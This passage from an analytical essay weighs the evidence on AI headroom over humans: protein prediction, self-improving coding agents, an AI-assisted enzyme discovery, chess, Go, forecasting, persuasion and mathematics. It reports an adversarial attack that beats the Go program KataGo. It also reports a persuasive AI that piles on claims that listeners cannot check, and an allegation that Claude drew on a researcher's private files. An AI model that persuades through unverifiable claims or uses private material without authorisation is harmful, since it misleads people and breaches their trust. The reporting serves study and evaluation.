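AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, got more out of data that people already had. Biologists had known for decades that a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. They also knew that when two of its building blocks touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across thousands of species gives hints about which parts touch. AlphaFold combines these hints with patterns it learned from measured structures.

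Every two years, research teams compete to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100, and a score above about 90 means the prediction is roughly as accurate as a measurement. For a decade, the winners scored around 40 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version scored 87 in 2020. The public archive of measured structures grew by less than a fifth between those two contests, so most of the improvement must have come from a better method.

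AlphaFold still needed the archive of measured protein structures, which biologists had been building since 1971. It held roughly 170,000 structures, many of which took months or years to measure. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, they cost about $17 billion. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists could skip measuring most of these only because they had already measured so many others. AlphaFold is also less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

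Scientists sometimes take a long time to see what they could learn from their data. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes such delays as a sign that more intelligence would lead to earlier discoveries.

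But part of this delay was unavoidable. When biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, they had no way to tell what the sequences were for. They worked that out in 2005, after sequencing enough viruses to see that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA. They then needed experiments to identify the molecules that cut DNA. A better mind might have saved several of the 25 years, but it could not have deduced gene editing from the data available in 1987.

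### Simulating instead of experimenting

A simulation can replace an experiment if scientists know the relevant laws and have enough computing power. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research used a specially built supercomputer to simulate the folding of twelve small proteins, atom by atom. The simulations produced roughly the right shapes without using a library of known structures. But the largest protein had only 80 amino acids, and the simulations covered at most a few thousandths of a second. Many proteins have several hundred amino acids and take much longer to fold.

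AlphaFold avoids this work by predicting the final shape without following the folding. For a biologist who only wants the shape, a prediction that takes minutes can replace months in the laboratory. In 2021 DeepMind reported confident predictions for 58 per cent of the building blocks in human proteins, while experiments had covered only 17 per cent. AlphaFold also estimates its accuracy for each part of a protein, which helps biologists decide what they still need to measure.

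However, it replaces only one kind of experiment. A protein's shape can help a chemist design a drug that blocks the protein, but can't show what will happen to patients who take the drug for five years. Nobody has anything like 170,000 clean measurements from which a machine could learn to predict that.

A simulation also can't reveal an effect that its laws leave out. A perfect simulation of the physics known in 1844 would have shown the wire glowing but not emitting electrons.

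### Collecting stepping stones faster

A machine that can't skip the stepping stones might still reach them sooner. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Darwin Gödel Machine* with a program that rewrites its own code. It starts with a single coding agent, a language model with tools for editing and running software. In each round, the program picks an agent, which reads the record of its earlier attempts at test tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The program then scores the new version on a benchmark. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores badly, and any archived version can be the starting point for a later one. The program is more likely to pick high scorers and versions with few descendants.

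After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from better tools and working methods. One version could edit a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and another made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

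These improvements, developed for an earlier language model, also worked with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent. Switching models alone did not change the original agent's score.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the program without open-ended exploration, so it kept no archive and always modified its most recent working agent. This version did worse on both benchmarks because one bad change made later improvements harder. But this is a weak test of open-ended exploration, because a program that always returned to its best agent so far would also recover from bad changes, without keeping agents merely because they were different.

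The ancestry of the winning SWE-bench agent gives Stanley better support. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a program that built only on the best agent so far would have abandoned that line. The drops may partly be luck, though, because with around 60 test tasks, an agent's score can easily be five or six percentage points too high or too low by chance.

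Later work tries to judge the stepping stones better. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates each agent using all of its descendants. An agent that scores badly itself can still rank highly if its descendants do well. This directly addresses the problem of deceptive objectives, but an agent needs some descendants before it can be rated this way, so the method relies more on quick hindsight than on foresight.

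Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, applies a similar search to algorithms. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each result, and a database keeps a varied set of good programs to build on. AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. The results got worse when DeepMind made every suggestion start from the original program, so that nothing could build on earlier finds, and also when it used only a small language model to make the suggestions. This suggests that both stepping stones and better suggestions helped the search.

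The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both need a computer to score every attempt. People chose how to score the attempts, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine they also set the rules for picking agents from the archive. Each of its runs on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and its best agent still fell short of the leading commercial systems of the time. These experiments are good evidence that machines can collect stepping stones automatically, but only where it's easy to tell whether a change helped.

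### A disputed discovery in biology

Anthropic's biologists tried something closer to what Stanley recommends. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they asked Claude, the company's AI model, for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. A similar pattern had first drawn attention to CRISPR. Anthropic announced the find in September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, and said that its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

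According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), biologists published the genome of one of these viruses in 2021 and identified the enzyme, but did not describe the repeats or a second gene beside them. On this account, the agents deduced something new from DNA data that had been public for years.

However, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his group had worked on the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says Claude had access to his draft thesis, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with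 collaborators. He suspects this material may have contributed to the find, but says he has no proof. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the sequences and guided the agents towards them. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic denies training Claude on users' transcripts.

If the agents worked independently, they did in less than a day what Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. The case shows much less if they had help from Mestre's work. Either way, his group seems to have found the sequences first, so the find is at most evidence that AI can reach a stepping stone faster than people, not that it can reach one they can't. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, which also suggests that several groups could have made the discovery.

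A test that Infobae describes is more informative about what the models can do. Anthropic gave seven of its models the DNA and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. When they had to use files and analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32 per cent, and in 39 per cent of its attempts it never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain two repeats. A machine can therefore miss a stepping stone simply because it doesn't look at the raw data.

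Nobody yet knows what the newly described enzyme system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* notes that human scientists carry out all the laboratory experiments, so the next steps will move at the pace of laboratory work.

### Research questions without an automatic score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems whose answers no computer could score. The team took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

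The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One grader called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The graders found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. But the agents rejected these ideas after small, badly designed tests and never went back to them. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and spent the remaining time documenting its failure to find a solution. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

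This resembles the robots that got stuck in the maze's dead ends. Finding stepping stones quickly is little use to a searcher that can't tell when to turn back. The Darwin Gödel Machine could return to an old version because its programmers had built that into the search. The agents in this study were free to start again from scratch but rarely did.

AI reviewers also pointed out to the agents many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case developers could use its judgements to train AI to do better research. But because both papers were bad, the researchers can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

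Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The original authors had also spent months on their questions, though lack of time doesn't explain why the agents stopped exploring so early. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team had publicly doubted that runaway superintelligence is close, which could have influenced the design. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw many of the same failures. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The study is good evidence of a weakness in the agents they tested, but that weakness doesn't limit every mind, since human researchers regularly abandon failing projects and start again.

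### Where thinking can replace trial and error

Amodei compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use without enough planes. He lists five things that can limit the returns to intelligence: experiments on cells, animals and people take time; data may be missing; some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict; laws and customs restrict what people can do; and so do the laws of physics. Fields can be roughly ranked by how much these factors limit them.

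| Field | Main limits | What better thinking could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | Computing power | Nearly all trial and error |
| Software and AI research | Computing power, and results that are hard to judge | Many small experiments, but few large training runs |
| Protein shapes | The supply of measured structures | Most routine measurements |
| New medicines | Slow experiments, noisy data, complexity and trial rules | Tests of poor candidates, but not the final trials |
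| Particle physics | Missing data | Very little until someone builds a larger accelerator |
| Weather on a given day next year | Chaos | Almost nothing |

Waiting for experiments can severely limit how much faster thinking helps. If a share w of a project's time goes on waiting, and everything else happens s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Choosing experiments better can matter more than thinking faster. Suppose a ten-year project includes four years of waiting for experiments. If everything else happens 100 times faster, the project still takes just over four years, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. Even infinitely fast thinking would not improve on that figure. But if the four years consist of twenty experiments, one after another, and a better mind can choose them well enough to need only five, the waiting falls to one year and the whole project takes about thirteen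 months.

Amodei estimates that many more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. One of his reasons is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Another explanation could be that an early success brings a scientist more money and better students. He adds that many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so different teams can work on them at once. Ten teams can make ten independent discoveries in the time one team needs for one, but not ten discoveries that each depend on the last.

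Amodei has an obvious interest in high estimates, since his company sells the AI that would do this work. But he expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first. He thinks intelligence could eventually get round most of them, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments or by helping to build a larger accelerator, and that only the laws of physics would remain as permanent limits.

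### Height or pace

If a better mind needs the same stepping stones as people but reaches them sooner, they limit only its pace. They could also limit how far it gets, if the number of possible routes grows faster than anyone can explore them. Suppose each step towards a discovery offers ten plausible options, only one of them leads on, and nobody can tell which until the end. A searcher who can try ten billion routes is sure to find a discovery ten steps away. Searching a thousand times faster adds only three steps. But a searcher whose better judgement narrows the ten options to two at each step can reach a discovery 33 steps away with the same ten billion attempts.

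Most real discoveries are easier than this, because people can often tell along the way that they have found something useful. People used relays to send telegraph messages, for example, long before anyone built a computer from them. If every correct step were recognisable at once, ten steps would need at most 100 attempts. The need for stepping stones would put a discovery permanently out of reach only if it lay at the end of a long chain of steps that gave no sign of their value, and if no mind could judge the options well enough to shorten the search. Such discoveries may exist, but nobody has shown that the ones people care about are like this, or that human judgement about which options to pursue is close to the best possible.

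So stepping stones seem mainly to limit pace, but pace can matter a great deal in a war or a commercial race, where a rival ten years ahead can do things that others can't do yet. The mind in 1844 would still have needed experiments to discover the electron. But with a relay computer already running, it would have had a good reason to look for a faster switch, and it would have known where to start, because Michael Faraday had been passing electric currents through low-pressure air in glass tubes since the 1830s.

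## How far machines have passed people where it can be measured

Machines already beat the best people at some tasks, where we can measure part of the headroom directly instead of inferring it from apes or the history of the computer. Chess has the longest record. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have kept improving since.

### Chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a player rated D points above the opponent,

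expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, 200 points means 76 per cent and 400 points means 91 per cent. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Stockfish, the strongest program, is rated roughly 3,650 on the CCRL list, which volunteers compile by playing programs against each other. If the two ratings are comparable, Carlsen at his best would score about 1.2 points in 100 games against Stockfish, or roughly two draws and 98 losses. This estimate is rough because the programs on the list hardly ever play people, so the two scales may no longer match.

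Another way to measure the gap is to give the person a head start. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, by 2½ to 1½ in four games, each of which he started with an advantage such as an extra pawn. Since 2024 a version of Leela Chess Zero trained to play without one of its knights has beaten grandmasters in fast games. A perfect opponent would win easily with an extra knight, so Leela can win these games only because people make mistakes.

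Nobody has solved chess, though computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces. Most experts believe that a full game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and the results of strong programs support this. In 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, reported in 2018, DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Today's best programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer championships make them start from lopsided openings. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and take days over a move, nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw.

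If a perfect player won two games in 100 against today's best program and drew the rest, it would score 51 per cent, a lead of only seven rating points. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who rates players by the quality of their moves, once put perfect play at about 3,600. The best programs have nominally passed that figure, so either his estimate was too low or their ratings are inflated. Either way, machines seem to have almost no headroom left in chess from the normal starting position.

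Draws also limit how high any rating could go. A player who can draw one game in ten against a perfect player scores 5 per cent, so the perfect player can't be more than about 510 points ahead of that player. Programs may have more room to improve at winning from bad positions, such as starting a game without a knight, because that depends on exploiting the opponent's mistakes, and nobody knows how well a program could do it.

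### Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to nil. After 40 days it won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

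AlphaGo Zero overtook human Go players in three days, without using anything people had learned in more than two thousand years of studying the game. But it was not an efficient learner in Chollet's sense. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, less than 4 per cent of the number AlphaGo Zero needed.

The best Go programs beat people in almost every even game, so players usually measure the gap in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. Before programs were strong, professionals often guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the world's leading player, took two stones against Tencent's Fine Art and lost in 77 moves. Professionals now generally think they need two or three against the best programs. If the old guess was right, the programs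 have little room left to improve, but the professionals who made it had never seen anyone play much better than they did.

The best human players have also improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a program to judge 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions hardly changed for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo, as players tried more unfamiliar moves. So even after centuries of competition, professionals had been playing below what people could achieve.

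The strongest Go programs still have flaws that much weaker players can exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 games out of 15 without using a computer during play. KataGo's developers then trained it on positions like these, but researchers found new attacks that still worked.

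Ratings are based on the assumption that someone who beats a strong player will also beat a weak one. That assumption fails here, because KataGo beats professionals and professionals would easily beat the attacking program, but the attacking program beats KataGo. KataGo is therefore superhuman against ordinary opponents but worse than a careful beginner in certain positions. A perfect player would do far better in those positions, so machines are further from perfect play in Go than their ordinary games suggest.

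### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Chess and Go may be unusual. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are few real-world mental tasks on which AI will outperform people by as much. They attribute the machines' lead in chess to speed, which they think matters little in most work. On many other tasks they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning that the outcome depends so much on chance that no person or machine can do much better than people already do.

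Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They added that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen) or limited patience in persuaders.

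This prediction is useful because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. It also implies that AI has little headroom on both tasks and will level off near the best people.

### What a small gap in forecasting scores means

Forecasting contests mostly use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. In the version used here, someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering fifty-fifty every time scores 0.25. (The Good Judgment Project's figures quoted earlier use a scale twice as long.) If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, then on average

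expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error. When an event has a 70 per cent chance, even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21, and someone who says 60 per cent expects 0.22. Such a small gap in scores can hide a large and valuable difference in knowledge. If a bet that pays a dollar costs 60 cents, someone who knows that the true chance is 70 per cent can expect a profit of about 17 per cent.

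As with roulette, the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. An election that looks like a coin toss to a newspaper reader may look 80 per cent certain to someone who has read every local poll. Nobody knows how much the irreducible error for wars and elections could fall with better information.

### Machines against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters like those from the Good Judgment Project. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best AI had a Brier score of 0.102, where lower is better, and the superforecasters' score was 0.017 lower. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a 68 per cent chance would roughly match the AI, and one who always gave it 71 per cent would roughly match the superforecasters. The institute estimated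 that AI was improving by about 0.017 points a year and would draw level around November 2026.

AI seems to have caught up slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several language models. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI. It also says the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions.

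Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms. These questions usually already have a market price or crowd estimate, which forecasters see before answering. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) worked out how much anyone improves on that price. The table uses ForecastBench's index, on which a score of 76 is roughly what someone would get by always giving the right answer a 76 per cent chance.

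| Forecaster, on market questions | Index in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Answering 50 per cent every time | 50 |
| ForecastBench's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Most of the basic models' apparent skill came from the market price they were shown, and they would have done better by copying it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, and their scores differ by far less than the uncertainty in either. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 market questions.

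Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters answered once and mostly alone, though they normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts. It also objects that many market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little judgement about world affairs. Both objections are reasonable, and the one about teams matters most here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams. But ForecastBench scores the median of 39 superforecasters' answers, which already removes many individual errors. A live contest between AI and a team that can discuss and update its forecasts would be better evidence than either organisation's arguments.

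Metaculus, a forecasting website, has held contests closer to that. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of its research, reports that a team of its professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI entries in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the four wins could have been due to chance. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals won again in a January to April 2026 tournament. As of May 2026, Metaculus's trend line showed AI forecasters with no elaborate software around them passing the professionals in about June 2027.

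In September 2026 an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cups for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A year earlier, one of Metaculus's own simple AI entries had finished 37th of 551.

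Results from a forecasting cup are weaker evidence than they sound. The strongest human forecasters may not enter, and with hundreds of entrants the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled. The scoring also rewards staying close to the answer for longer, which favours an entrant that can check the news constantly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

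He does think AI forecasters are now close to people. He says an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, and that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. He used to think judgement from experience mattered more, but now suspects that people use it partly because they have no time for the full analysis. If he is right, speed matters in forecasting too, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about most tasks.

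### Whether forecasting has room at the top

So far the prediction about forecasting has held, since AI has matched the best people on some tests and hasn't clearly passed them. But an AI that was going to pass them would also have to match them first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the next year or two should show whether AI levels off near the best people or keeps improving.

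Forecasts can be more accurate than market prices, if Good Judgment's latest figures are a guide. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 American Senate races with prices on the betting site Polymarket on the day before the November election. The comparison included no AI, and Good Judgment's forecasters scored 0.086 against the market's 0.101, where lower is better, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska.

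However, the 16 races were held on the same night, so they are far from independent tests. The forecasters were more confident than the market about the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, and the Democrats won all four. This could reflect better judgement of each race, or a single correct guess that the Democrats would have a good night.

AI may also have more room to improve on types of questions that are rare in forecasting contests. Decision-makers often want to know how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still thought it was worse than superforecasters. We know even less about forecasts several years ahead, because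 capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check such forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow their human forecasters simple automated tools, and argue that AI can't usefully be called more intelligent than people who have its help. Their view becomes harder to test as people start to use language models. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved their forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent. If people with AI forecast as well as AI alone, they may be adding something, or they may have learned to accept its answer.

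### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is stronger and less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told participants which they were talking to. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of participants who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

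| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research, and choice of topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
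| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | two further sessions of 4 hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results rose by only about one point after coaching, which could be chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's ability separately, the best person's estimate was 9.9 points, compared with about 14 for the AI.

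Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group they talked to. This is a large margin for political persuasion, where most messages have tiny effects, but it is much smaller than a chess program's lead over a grandmaster.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words at a time, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly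 tell when a persuader was making things up.

Tripling the number of claims added about four points. As a crude estimate, another four points would take about 110 claims if that pattern continued. At the AI's usual density, that is some 5,700 words, which would take most people over 20 minutes to read, so readers' time and patience would soon limit this way of persuading. A machine might get further with fewer words if it found better arguments or knew which ones would work on a particular person. The experiments showed no sign of this, since the AI had no lead once its messages were the same length as people's.

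When the researchers questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This supports the earlier argument that lasting influence over someone takes repeated contact.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

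None of this strictly refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own self-interest. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Their essay had already dismissed a similar test by other researchers, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often donate to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or their password would be a fairer test, though it's hard to run ethically.

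But the results do undermine the reason they gave. If chance and stubbornness left so little room above skilled people, the AI should not have moved opinions 50% further than elite debaters did. The lead disappeared at human speed, which fits their view that speed is the main thing people lack. But they also said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and here it was enough to beat world champions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only typed conversations between strangers, and disabled copying and pasting so people couldn't use prepared text. A salesperson talking face to face, or an old friend, might still be more persuasive than the AI.

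### Mathematics

Mathematics, like chess, has exact feedback, because a proof is either valid or not. But it has no opponent and no obvious ceiling.

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from unpublished maths problems that a computer can mark. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best systems.

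Few individual mathematicians could match that, because the problems come from many specialities. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians four and a half hours to solve some of the easier FrontierMath problems, and the average team solved about 19 per cent. People would do far better with months to work, so part of the machine's lead is again speed and breadth. Somebody had to know the answer to every problem before it went into the test, so a perfect score can't show that a machine has gone beyond what mathematicians collectively know.

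Unsolved problems can show whether machines have gone beyond what people have achieved. Many attempts have used problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, more than a thousand of which are listed on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open ones. Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. This was useful but not new mathematics, and it shows that a machine's success on "unsolved" problems can partly reflect published work that people had overlooked.

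The largest claim so far came in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

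A Lean proof removes almost all doubt about the reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the title. For the other manuscripts, specialists have to check the whole argument, which can take months for a difficult paper. A correct theorem may also be one that nobody had bothered to prove. The number of manuscripts is good evidence of the model's speed, but how far it exceeds the best mathematicians depends on how many of its correct results people had tried hard to prove without success.

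### Margins, noise and the choice of tasks

Machines have their largest lead over people in chess and Go, where a program can easily play millions of games and every game has a clear result. They are roughly level with people in forecasting, where questions take weeks or months to resolve and luck decides much of the score. These cases suggest, but don't prove, that machines' lead shrinks as feedback becomes noisier and harder to get.

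The contrast between chess and forecasting is broadly right, but part of it comes from how each is scored. A chess game combines dozens of decisions, so a small advantage on each move becomes a near-certain win. Forecasting scores are averages per question. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance, and one forecaster says 70 while a rival says 80. On a single question, the rival gets the better score 70 per cent of the time despite knowing less. Over 100 independent questions like this, the better forecaster comes out ahead about 84 per cent of the time, and over 1,000 almost always, so a forecasting match of that length might look as one-sided as chess.

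Persuasion fits the pattern less well. Its results are noisy, and nobody can easily run millions of trials on real people, yet general-purpose models have clearly beaten experts with little more than written instructions. They did so by producing more text in the same time, which needs no special training in persuasion. Exact feedback doesn't guarantee a large margin over people either, since people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly.

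The choice of tasks also biases the evidence. A clear score lets researchers compare machines with people, but it also gives developers something to train on, so machines tend to improve fastest on the tasks we can measure best. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the professional tasks that are easiest to test usually have the least in common with what makes the profession difficult. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research tasks whose answers no computer could score, and the agents did far worse than results in mathematics would suggest. Averaging over chess, Go and mathematics therefore probably exaggerates how far ahead machines are in general.

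Tests can also understate headroom. FrontierMath includes only problems people have solved, a stronger chess player cannot beat an opponent who plays well enough to draw, and forecasting contests favour questions that resolve within a few months. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor picked a task, forecasting, with unusually little room for improvement, and that forecasting, not chess, will turn out to be the exception. It compares their test to asking whether AI can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that depends entirely on luck. The comparison goes too far, because skilled forecasters reliably beat unskilled ones. But if a machine levelled off at the human level in forecasting, that would be little evidence about engineering, where chance affects results much less.

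## What headroom does to forecasts of superintelligence

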